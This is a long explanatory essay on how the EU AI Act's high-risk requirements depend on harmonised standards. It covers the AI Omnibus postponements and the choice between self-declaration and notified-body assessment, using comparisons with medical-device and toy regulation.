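Article 41 allows the Commission to write *common specifications* itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that departs from the request or doesn't adequately address fundamental rights. A provider that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a standard. A provider that uses another method must show that the method is at least equivalent, so common specifications are somewhat less voluntary than standards.

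The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. Its stated reason was the value of a process that reflects the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. Writing the specifications itself would also have meant deciding what "appropriate" accuracy means, probably with less practical knowledge than the committee has. In its February reply, the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. In the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is quicker, but following it brings no presumption of conformity.

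The AI Omnibus, the European Union's amendment to the AI Act, has added to the standards bodies' work. Its preamble calls on the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that serve both the AI Act and the law on the product concerned, such as medical-device law for a surgical robot. These joint standards are meant to save firms from testing and documenting the same thing twice. But they are also supposed to be based on the harmonised standards already cited under each law. Only the quality-management standard has been cited under the AI Act so far, so the joint standards will have to wait for the others.

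Some of the duplication can end sooner. The draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), does not require a separate quality management system and recommends that medical-device makers build its requirements into their existing one. The Omnibus repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act that a high-risk system meeting that law's essential cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers the latter. The Cyber Resilience Act's standards are also only starting to arrive, with the first published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

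### What "appropriate" would mean for a credit score

Suppose a bank buys a system to estimate each applicant's chance of default, and 500 of its 10,000 applicants would fail to repay. A system that approves everybody is right in 95% of cases. A second system turns down 1,000 people, of whom 300 would have defaulted. It wrongly refuses 700 applicants and wrongly approves 200, so it is right in 91% of cases. The simplest measure of accuracy, the share of correct decisions, therefore rates the first system higher even though it identifies no defaulters.

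The bank would still choose the second system, because if a bad loan costs it ten times as much as turning away a good customer, that system cuts the cost of errors by nearly half. But the bank's accounts don't show the harm to the 700 people who would have repaid, and these people may be concentrated in one age group or one part of town. Whether 91% is appropriate depends on how heavily a wrongful refusal should weigh against a bad loan, and on how much worse the system should be allowed to perform for one group than on average. Better measures exist, such as how reliably the system ranks defaulters below people who repay, but choosing among them requires the same judgement. The test data are also incomplete, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

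Human oversight could be tested by giving loan officers 200 applications, deliberately corrupting the scores on 20, and counting how many of those scores the officers overturn. If they overturn only two, the override button provides little protection. The test would be reasonably reproducible, but the result would depend on the bank's staff and how many minutes they have for each file, which the vendor doesn't control. Article 14 accordingly has the vendor build some safeguards into the system and identify others for the bank to carry out. It doesn't specify how many errors the officers must catch.

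The accuracy standard is unlikely to supply the missing pass mark. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. A standard that has to serve credit scoring, exam marking and border control can hardly set a minimum accuracy for credit scoring. It can require the vendor to choose a measure, justify the choice, test the system and report the result.

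The more advanced drafts also tend to focus on process. According to ETUC, the risk-management draft contains methods for determining whether a provider's measures reduce risk to an acceptable level. The data draft goes a little further and defines metrics for qualities such as representativeness and completeness. The quality-management draft has clauses on management responsibility, validation, changes to the system and monitoring after sale. It also has clauses on the firm's resources and competence, both of which standards should leave out under the Commission's checklist. These clauses were hard to avoid because Article 17 is itself about the firm.

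For the bank's vendor, then, the standards will probably require a documented procedure for validating the system, but no particular score. Such process standards have some value, and medical-device makers have worked with them for years. An inspector with the vendor's file could catch a good deal of bad practice, such as never testing the system on applicants over 60, or finding a serious problem and selling the system anyway. The difficult case is a vendor that followed every step and still sold a poor system. Rules on lead paint set a limit, but here the inspector would have to supply a threshold that neither the law nor the standard contains, and defend it in court against the presumption of conformity.

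Sector-specific standards could help, because the people writing them can base thresholds on experience in that sector. But the joint standards in the Omnibus cover products such as machines and medical devices, not credit scoring.

### Whether standards bodies should decide

If a standard did contain a threshold for credit scoring, a private committee would have decided how many creditworthy people a bank may wrongly refuse. Critics object that private bodies should not settle questions of fundamental rights. The Ombudsman's office acknowledged the problem when it announced an inquiry in 2025, noting that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems to protect those rights (International Ombudsman Institute, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*).

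Critics also question who gets to make these choices. The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that large technology companies dominate JTC 21, and that the public cannot see the members' affiliations or the minutes. At a meeting of standards officials in January, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part, and that its own right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". The national bodies hold the votes, and the unions do not have an expert in each of the 34. At a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum argued that the EU should not outsource harmonised standards to this system and should give the work to an accountable body, according to the committee's summary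 (EESC, 2026).

The Commission replies that legislators have already made the political choice, and that turning it into specifications takes technical expertise. It reviews the resulting standards before citing them, anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and the Parliament and member states can object afterwards. The Commission also funds some of the participation that critics find lacking. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, for work on all standards, not only those on AI. It also cited a survey of the committee's membership in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

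The point about expertise is sound, but the survey provides limited evidence. ETUC reports 146 responses and cautions that they may not be representative. "Independents" could include consultants, who do not have to disclose their clients. The Commission could not check this because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The claim that legislators have already made the choice is harder to accept. In the credit example they left it open, so someone else has to make it. The committee decides if the standard sets a threshold, but if the standard prescribes only a process, the decision falls mostly to the vendor, which is less accountable to the public. Anyone who objects to both should want a public authority to set the threshold, and Article 41 already gives the Commission that power where standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights.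 Moledo's position is at least consistent on this point, though his accountable body would need to find the same experts.

The EU's Court of Justice has been treating standards more and more like law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective building stone in Ireland, it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it, and that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), where two non-profits had asked for free access to four standards, mostly on toys, it found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

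The 2024 ruling concerned finished standards. In an April letter included in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court did not decide whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that disclosing the preparatory papers before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Standards bodies earn money from these texts; DIN, for example, sells the human-oversight draft from €105.20. On this view, the public may read the finished standard but has no right to see who argued for what during drafting.

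Anjinho closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She was less satisfied with transparency, and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures. She also made a series of suggestions, which the Commission is free to ignore. CEN and CENELEC are outside her mandate because they are private organisations.

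## Compliance deadlines and why they move

The European Commission gave the standards bodies until April 2025, and then until August 2025, to deliver standards for high-risk AI, but they missed both deadlines. The high-risk requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but with the standards still unfinished, the EU postponed them. It published the new dates on 24 July 2026, nine days before the requirements would have taken effect.

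### Kinds of date

A law *enters into force* when it becomes part of the legal order, which the AI Act did on 1 August 2024. The Commission and national governments could then begin setting up the system the Act requires, but companies had no obligations under it yet. Companies must comply from the *application date*, which can differ between parts of a law.

A *transition period* gives people extra time to comply with new rules. For example, the AI Act requires providers of AI image generators to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way. A generator launched after 2 August 2026 had to do this from the start, while providers of older ones had four more months.

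*Grandfathering* is more generous because it exempts products already on sale from the new rules, often for good, unless somebody changes them significantly. Under a *grace period on fines*, the duty binds everyone, but the authority does not yet punish violations. The EU did this for general-purpose models, whose providers had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them.

Legislators don't always distinguish between these terms. In the preamble to the AI Omnibus, the European Union calls its grandfathering rule a "grace period", although a provider covered by it may never have to comply.

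### The calendar after the Omnibus

| What applies | Date in the 2024 Act | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that produces sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
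| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that older generators had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems for listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

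The 2030 date was already in the 2024 Act, although the law firm Cooley lists it as a postponement from 2026. The last row shows that governments also gave themselves another year to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where firms can try out new systems.

The postponement is narrower than many headlines suggested, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns firms against treating it as a broad pause. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports, for instance, that banks welcomed the extra time for high-risk systems but still had to tell customers about chatbots from August. For AI in machinery, equivalent requirements under machinery law must apply by 2 August 2028.

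### How the dates moved

In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the deadline to the availability of standards and other compliance tools. Once the Commission confirmed that these were available, the requirements would apply after six months for the listed uses and after 12 months for regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The proposal also set a latest start date, because otherwise a missing standard would have delayed the requirements indefinitely. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, gives that date as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the tools were available, a hiring tool would have had to comply from 1 September. Without that confirmation, it would have had to comply from 2 December.

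The Council and the Parliament rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates. For listed uses, they adopted the Commission's backstop, the latest date its proposal allowed, so providers knew their deadline in advance. The choice may have made little practical difference, because most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026 and an early start looked unlikely under either design.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Providers that wanted to be safe therefore had to keep preparing for the August deadline until late July. If the talks had run a few weeks longer, the requirements would have applied without the standards and, in some countries, without a working authority to enforce them.

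In recital 2 of the amendment, legislators explained the delay by saying that late standards and national arrangements had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Public authorities and standards bodies were responsible for both, so it would have been hard to blame providers for being unready. But job applicants and borrowers weren't to blame either, and they will wait 16 months longer for protection. Legislators wrote that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection. That may be true of the requirements themselves, but people will have less protection during the months when nobody has to meet them.

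In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus from the opposite position, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has merely gained time. She has a point about the deadlines, because a later date does not make "sufficiently representative" data any easier to define, and it helps only if the standards bodies and governments use the time.

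### One hiring tool, two launch dates

Suppose a vendor sells the first copy of a CV-screening tool on 15 November 2027, and a competitor sells the first copy of a nearly identical tool on 15 January 2028. The vendors' duties differ a great deal because only the first launch falls before 2 December 2027.

| | First sold in November 2027 | First sold in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first sale | No high-risk duties | Risk management, technical file, quality management system, conformity assessment, declaration and CE mark |
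| More copies, same design | Still no high-risk duties | The existing assessment covers them, and the vendor monitors the tool in use |
| After a significant design change | All the high-risk duties, for the first time | A new assessment, without repeating tests that the change does not affect |
| If intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030, even without a change | No extra deadline |

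The bans apply to both tools throughout, so the November vendor could not, for example, add a feature that reads employees' emotions at work. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law also apply to both tools throughout.

The Omnibus clarified that the exemption in the second row covers the "type and model" of a system, so lawfully selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. The November vendor can go on supplying the same tool to new customers in 2029 or 2035. New toy rules, by contrast, apply to each newly sold toy train, even if the maker has sold the same design for decades.

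The vendor loses the exemption when it significantly changes the design. If it adds video analysis in March 2028, it has to do everything its competitor did before launch. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The preamble to the 2024 Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the definition of "substantial modification" refers to what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, and the November tool never had one. An inspector would have to compare the new version with whatever records the vendor kept of the old one.

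The exemption gives vendors a reason to rush out a first copy in November 2027 and then leave the design alone. The second effect is worse, because a vendor that discovers a bias in its tool might hesitate to rebuild it. But the exemption probably won't last as long for software as it would for a lift, because customers expect new features and suppliers retire old language models.

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk requirements by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, which also changed which systems are exempt. Under the original calendar, a hiring tool first sold in March 2027 would have had to meet every requirement from its first day. It now counts as an existing system and, like other tools launched between those dates, may never have to comply unless it changes significantly. Only tools intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date even if they don't change significantly.

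### What happened with medical devices

The EU had a similar experience with medical devices. In 2017 it adopted a stricter regulation to replace its older directives. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices needed new certificates from notified bodies, which had to apply for designation again before they could issue any. The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but legislators postponed it to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Certificates issued under the old directives could remain valid until May 2024 at the latest.

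The number of certifiers grew slowly. There were 18 designated bodies in 2020, according to the trade association Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025). The table combines that survey's yearly counts with figures from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which is also the source of the last row. Applications and certificates are running totals.

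| Date | Notified bodies | Applications | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 25 | 3,920 | 502 |
| October 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

BioWorld (2022) reported in November that more than 17,000 old certificates were set to expire by the end of 2024. Notified bodies had issued 921 new ones between April and October 2022, or about 150 a month. At that pace, they would have needed more than nine years to issue 17,000, although this is a rough estimate because one new certificate doesn't always replace exactly one old one. Hospitals risked losing devices because their certificates would expire, even though nobody had found the devices unsafe.

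Legislators extended the deadline again in March 2023. The European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* page describes the extension as staggered and conditional. Certificates for higher-risk devices could remain valid until the end of 2027, and those for other devices until the end of 2028. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024, sign a contract with one by that September, and make no significant changes to the device in the meantime. The same amendment abolished the "sell-off" date, after which old devices still in warehouses and shops could no longer have been sold.

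Manufacturers responded to the condition by filing more applications. Between February and June 2024, the months around the filing deadline, the number rose by 5,563, the largest increase between any two of the institute's counts. But in June 2024, 23 notified bodies, nearly half of those that answered, reported that fewer than a quarter of the submissions they received were complete.

Certification was still slow in February 2026, when 62% of the bodies that had issued certificates for quality management systems typically took 13 to 18 months from signed contract to certificate. When they also had to certify the product, 51% took 13 to 18 months and another 31% took 19 to 24. But the remaining queue is shorter than the table suggests, because the application total includes refused and withdrawn applications and 9,724 requests to change existing certificates. One application can also lead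 to several certificates.

The notified bodies' share of the blame for these delays is less clear than the industry's complaints suggest. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions to bottlenecks at these certifiers. But IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of the 2025 survey results, attributes 58% of the average certification time to the manufacturer and 42% to the notified body. Both more notified bodies and better documentation from manufacturers would have shortened the wait.

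The delays also harmed patients. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product range to cope with the new rules. In *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe's complex Medical Devices* (2025), MedTech Europe blames certification bottlenecks for leaving patients with fewer products. MedTech Europe represents manufacturers and wants lighter rules, but the European Parliamentary Research Service also lists delays in patient access among the problems.

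After years of extending manufacturers' deadlines, the Commission proposed a wider revision of the device rules in December 2025. The revision would introduce time limits for completing conformity assessments (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

The precedent doesn't apply equally to all high-risk AI. The vendor of a CV-screening tool assesses its own product, so it doesn't have to wait for a notified body. The precedent is much closer for AI in medical devices. Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and the Parliament kept these devices fully under the AI Act in the Omnibus deal, against the Commission's wishes. Suppose a company wants to launch a new surgical robot just after 2 August 2028. If the combined assessment takes 13 to 18 months, the company would need to sign a contract with a notified body between February and July 2027, quite possibly before the relevant standards exist.

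### Fixed or conditional dates

Supporters of fixed dates can point out that compliance needs money and staff, and that a manager can get a budget much more easily for a deadline of 2 December 2027 than for one that falls six months after a decision that hasn't been made. Fixed dates also reward firms that prepare early, but only if the dates hold. A provider that spent heavily to be ready for August 2026 saw its slower rivals get another 16 months without penalty.

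Another weakness of conditional dates is that the committee drafting the AI standards includes experts from companies that will have to follow them. If a duty begins only when the standard is finished, those companies gain time from any long argument about wording, whether or not they prolong it deliberately. The Commission's backstop would have limited how much time they could gain.

The case against fixed dates is that setting a deadline for manufacturers does not ensure that certifiers and standards will be ready by then. If the rules take effect before they are, cautious firms may stop selling while careless ones carry on, and the authority has little basis for judging which products comply. Legislators who foresee this will postpone the deadline, and firms learn to expect delays.

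Suppose a vendor that puts off its preparations saves €50,000 if the deadline moves, but loses €200,000 in rushed work and missed sales if it holds. Waiting pays only if the vendor thinks a postponement is more than 80% likely. Few vendors would have been that confident in 2024, but after one postponement more of them may be. If the vendor also expects nobody to check, it will expect to lose less if the deadline holds. If that loss falls to €50,000, waiting pays whenever a postponement is more likely than not. The more vendors wait, the stronger the case for another delay, because legislators will be reluctant to shut an unprepared industry out of the market.

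The history of medical devices supports both sides. The rush of applications in spring 2024 suggests that firms respond to a deadline for something they control, such as filing an application, but the backlog shows that the same deadline can do little about things outside their control. The 2023 extension reflected this by giving more time only to manufacturers that had applied, though many applied with incomplete files.

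The Omnibus gave every provider of a high-risk system the extra time without conditions. Legislators could have kept the August 2026 deadline for the duties that depend least on standards, such as keeping a technical file, whose contents an annex to the Act already lists. The file would have had gaps, because it must also show how the system meets the other requirements. But inspectors would have had a document to review, and providers would have had to start work on compliance.

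Whether the new dates are more credible than the old ones depends mostly on the standards. In recital 40, legislators call on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the requirements apply even if it doesn't. Even if everything goes to plan, some of the help will arrive late, because the Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before providers of the listed systems need it.

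A second postponement would need another law. The first took eight months from proposal to publication, so at the same speed the Commission would have to propose a new delay by about April 2027 to postpone the December deadline in time. Legislators can move faster in an emergency, but if there is no proposal by the end of spring, a provider that is still waiting to comply is taking a considerable risk.

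### Duties first, fines later

The duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, have been binding since January 2026, but a grace period delays fines until January 2027. In the meantime, companies can take their questions to a government support desk.

Jo (조, 2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that by late September the desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the transparency duties. Companies were still unsure how to label AI-generated content and which systems counted as "high-impact", the Korean category closest to high-risk. That confusion is an argument against the law but also for its design. A company already under a duty has a reason to ask what it means, and the regulator can find out which provisions are unclear before it fines anyone. The EU will get fewer such questions about high-risk systems while its compliance deadline is more than a year away.

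The drawback of the grace period is that a firm can ignore a duty that carries no fine. Guidance is also still late. Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* (서울신문, 2026) reports that the government is revising its criteria for high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest. Companies could therefore face fines before they have the criteria. According to Kim's *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (김, 2026), the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, has asked the government to extend the grace period for this reason, and small firms and start-ups also say they are not ready.

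## Self-declaration and third-party assessment

From December 2027, a vendor must carry out its own conformity assessment before launching a new hiring tool. A company that sells face-recognition software may have to use a notified body, depending on which standards exist by then. For a surgical robot, the procedure comes mostly from medical-device law. These differences matter because only an outside assessor could stop a bad system before sale against its maker's wishes.

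### What conformity assessment is

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's legal definition of conformity assessment, which does not specify who must show that a product meets the requirements.

Several related words have narrower meanings. An *audit* examines how the vendor of a hiring tool works, for instance whether it follows its own procedures for testing updates. An *evaluation* measures what the tool does, such as how many suitable applicants it overlooks, but the result counts as a pass or a fail only once somebody sets a limit. In a *certification*, an outside body confirms in writing that the tool or the vendor's procedures meet the requirements. A *licence* is a public authority's permission to sell. A conformity assessment can include an audit and an evaluation. It ends in a certificate if a notified body carries it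 out, and otherwise only in the vendor's own declaration.

EU legislators choose assessment procedures for each type of product from a common menu of eight *modules*, lettered A to H. With their variants there are 16. These five show the main differences:

| Module | What happens | What it tends to catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: internal control | The maker checks its own product | Faults that a careful maker looks for | Faults the maker overlooks or would rather ignore |
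| A2: internal control with random checks | The maker checks, and an accredited in-house or outside body supervises product checks at random intervals | Products that don't match the maker's file | Faults in products outside the sample |
| B: type examination | A notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen | Design faults, such as a wheel that comes off | Anything that changes afterwards |
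| H: full quality assurance | A notified body approves and monitors the maker's quality system | Careless procedures and missing tests | A poor product from a well-organised firm |
| H1: full quality assurance with design examination | The same, and the notified body also examines the design | Both careless procedures and design faults | Problems that appear only in use, between two audits |

Legislators designed these modules for factories. A notified body can examine one wooden train under Module B, and a second module is then used to ensure that the next 50,000 trains match it. Copies of a hiring tool are identical, so the second step adds little, but the tool changes through updates and new data. Jacobs and colleagues therefore argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for systems that keep learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. They say the assessor must also examine how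 the firm deals with unexpected behaviour, and return after the sale. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, so one would expect them to favour outside assessment. But their argument fits what CERRE found about hiring tools that change after sale.

The AI Act has two procedures of its own. Annex VI sets out internal control, which is similar to Module A but adds a check of the provider's quality management system. Under Annex VII, which largely mirrors Module H1, a notified body assesses the quality system and the technical file, can run tests, and keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards.

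### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the Act assigns the procedures.

| High-risk system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII, with a notified body |
| The seven other groups of listed uses, including hiring, education and credit | Annex VI, without a notified body |
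| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the law on that product, extended to the AI Act's requirements |

The rule for biometrics, which the European Commission's *Article 43* page reproduces, makes the notified body a substitute for missing standards. So far only the quality-management standard is available. If the one on accuracy is still missing in December 2027, the face-recognition company will probably need a notified body. Once all the standards are available and the company follows them, it can assess its own product. (When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.)

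The hiring vendor has no such choice and assesses its own tool, even if it ignores every standard and invents its own method of testing for bias. Under toy law, a toymaker that did the same would have to use a notified body, so an unusual toy can face more outside scrutiny before sale than unusual hiring software.

The Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, adds two checks for AI in regulated products to the procedure in the product's own law: an examination of the AI system's technical file and an assessment of the provider's quality system, with continued surveillance of the quality system. The original Act had added only the file examination. In 2025 the Commission proposed adding the quality-system assessment but dropping the rules on examining the file. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would merely leave the opposite weakness, since some products could then pass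 on the basis of the firm's procedures alone. If an AI system in a regulated product is also on the list of high-risk uses, it follows the product route.

However, a product with a high-risk AI component does not always need assessment by a notified body. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product "requires" third-party assessment, and some product laws require it only from manufacturers that haven't applied harmonised standards. Read literally, the Act might not cover such a product at all, because its manufacturer can avoid third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues preferred to read the Act as treating the AI as high-risk anyway, because Article 43 would otherwise regulate a case that could never arise. The Omnibus supports their reading, but according to recital 20, a manufacturer can still rely on standards where the product's own law allows this, and need not use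 a notified body just because the product contains high-risk AI.

A ride-on toy car might have an AI system that brakes before the child hits a wall. The brake is a safety component, so the AI is probably high-risk. Toy law lets the maker do its own assessment if it applies the toy standards. Under the amended Article 43, the maker may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until these cover every requirement, a notified body has to assess the car. As with face recognition, completing the standards would let the maker avoid outside assessment.

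The product route can also miss dangerous AI, because whether the AI counts as high-risk depends on how legislators rated the product, usually before anyone thought of putting AI into it. If a product has never needed third-party assessment, adding an AI safety component doesn't make that AI high-risk, even if the AI makes the product more dangerous. Machinery law partly addresses this by requiring a notified body to assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. Medical-device law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, even in the highest risk class. Custom-made software whose advice on a diagnosis could lead to a patient's death may therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably didn't intend this, and call for an urgent correction.

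### A hiring vendor assesses its own tool

Suppose a firm with 20 employees has built a program that ranks job applicants and wants to launch it in January 2028. The firm first decides whether the program is high-risk. The Act exempts a system with a listed high-risk use if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A provider that claims this exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system. The firm's program determines which applicants the recruiter sees first, so it is very unlikely to qualify, and the firm treats it as high-risk.

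The procedure has three steps, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. First, the firm verifies that its own quality management system complies with Article 17. It may follow EN 18286 for this, and the Omnibus allows it a simplified system because it is small. Second, it uses its technical file to judge whether the program meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The file describes the program's purpose, design, training data and tests. Small firms may fill in a simplified form, which notified bodies must also accept. Third, the firm checks that it developed the program, and plans to monitor it, as the file describes.

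Testing requires the most judgement from the firm. Article 9 requires it to test the program against measures and thresholds defined beforehand, but lets it choose them. The firm might decide, for example, that the shortlisting rate for suitable applicants over 50 may be at most 12 percentage points lower than for younger ones. It then runs the program on old applications that experienced recruiters have already judged. If the program shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants under 50 and 70% of those over 50, the gap is ten points and the program passes, though it would have failed if the firm had set the threshold at eight.

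The firm then signs the EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (in digital form, because the product is software) and registers itself and the program in the EU database. It can now sell the program in all 27 member states, although nobody outside the firm has read the file.

If Annex VII had applied, a notified body would have read the firm's documentation. The body has no official limit for the age gap either, so it might well have accepted the 12 points, but it would have asked where the figure came from. It might also have noticed that the firm compared age groups but overlooked applicants with disabilities, and it could have run its own tests. It would have returned later to check whether the firm was doing the monitoring it had promised, whereas Annex VI requires only a one-time check.

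### How well self-declaration works for other products

No provider has yet declared that a high-risk AI system conforms to binding rules, so the evidence has to come from other products, and the best is on toys. Only about 3% of new toys in the EU go through third-party assessment, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023), which also collects several sets of inspection results. The industry association Toy Industries of Europe has made its own test purchases. Its *TIE Shopping Exercise 2025 report* (2025) describes how it chose the toys, and *New data*, an article from the Nuremberg toy fair Spielwarenmesse, gives the results.

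| Sample | Result | Main limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9,200 in-depth inspections by national authorities, 2016 to May 2022 | 43% non-compliant, more than half of those for substantive safety risks | Inspectors chose toys they thought likely to fail | European Commission |
| Plastic toys from outside the EU, bought online for a joint inspection in 2021 | 84% failed safety requirements | One kind of toy and one sales channel | European Commission |
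| 70 toys from non-EU sellers on seven online platforms, 2025 | 86% posed safety risks | Unbranded toys only, some chosen because they looked like known dangerous ones | Spielwarenmesse |
| The whole market for toys and childcare items | 3–20% break chemical rules | Three scenarios, not a measurement | European Commission |

The failure rate depends heavily on who picked the toys. Inspectors with a small budget rightly go after suspicious products, so their 43% failure rate is a poor guide to the average toy. Toy Industries of Europe, whose members compete with the sellers it tested, cautions that its results don't reflect all the toys on those platforms. The Commission concedes that nobody can quantify the share of non-compliant toys precisely. In its *Product safety baseline compliance research*, Britain's product-safety regulator, OPSS, also noted a general absence of good national data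 on compliance. It commissioned a study partly to work out how to collect them.

A bigger weakness here is that none of the figures in the table compares self-declared toys with toys that a notified body has examined. A toy can fail because its maker was careless, because its maker lied, or because the seller never did an assessment. Outside assessment would help mostly with carelessness.

Testing companies draw a firmer conclusion. Intertek (2023) cites a market study by its trade association, the TIC Council, and concludes that the EU market is "still full of non-compliant self-declared CE-marked products" and that their number seems to be growing. Intertek would gain customers if testing became compulsory. The official alerts it also cites don't show growth. There were 2,117 in 2022, compared with 2,130 in the Commission's count for 2021. Alerts also cover only what authorities caught,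 which depends on how hard they looked. A survey of self-declared products can support compulsory testing only if certified products are selected and tested in the same way.

The United States and the EU chose different ways to assess toy safety. In 2007 there was a wave of toy recalls on both sides of the Atlantic, including 436,000 Mattel toy cars with too much lead in the paint. A 2008 US law required independent laboratory testing for certain children's products, while the EU kept self-declaration when it revised its toy directive in 2009. Ismail, Wan Haniff and colleagues (2020) compared the two systems in a peer-reviewed article, *The Approach to Safety of Children’s Toys*, and concluded that independent testing gives consumers important extra protection.

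Their conclusion is plausible, but they reached it by comparing laws and earlier publications, and did not test any toys. They count 231 American and European recalls of children's products in 2007, and 28 American toy recalls in 2017. These figures don't show that testing reduced recalls, because they cover different products and places. The American law also limited lead and made a voluntary toy standard compulsory, so even a real fall in recalls could have had causes other than testing. Even with compulsory testing, inspectors are still needed. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the volume of products arriving at American ports makes it hard to ensure that children's products comply.

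### Whether more AI systems should have an outside assessor

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) made the best-known criticism of the proposed Act's reliance on self-declaration, which was that almost no system would need an outside assessor. Most of the listed uses had internal control from the start, and biometric systems could switch to it once standards existed. This matters because a rejected applicant usually can't see that a program treated her unfairly, the way a shopper can see that a toaster has caught fire, so there will be fewer complaints to correct a provider's mistakes.

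Five years later, the criticism still holds for the listed uses. Providers in seven of the eight groups never need a notified body, and those in the eighth will no longer need one once they can follow a full set of standards. The criticism is much less accurate for AI in medical devices and other products whose own laws already require a notified body.

Defenders of the Act reply that outside assessment of every system would be slow and expensive, and that the assessor would know no more than the provider. In the Act's preamble, legislators wrote that product certifiers had limited experience with this kind of risk, and that third-party assessment should therefore have a limited role in an initial phase. Medical devices show the risk of requiring everyone to use notified bodies before there are enough of them.

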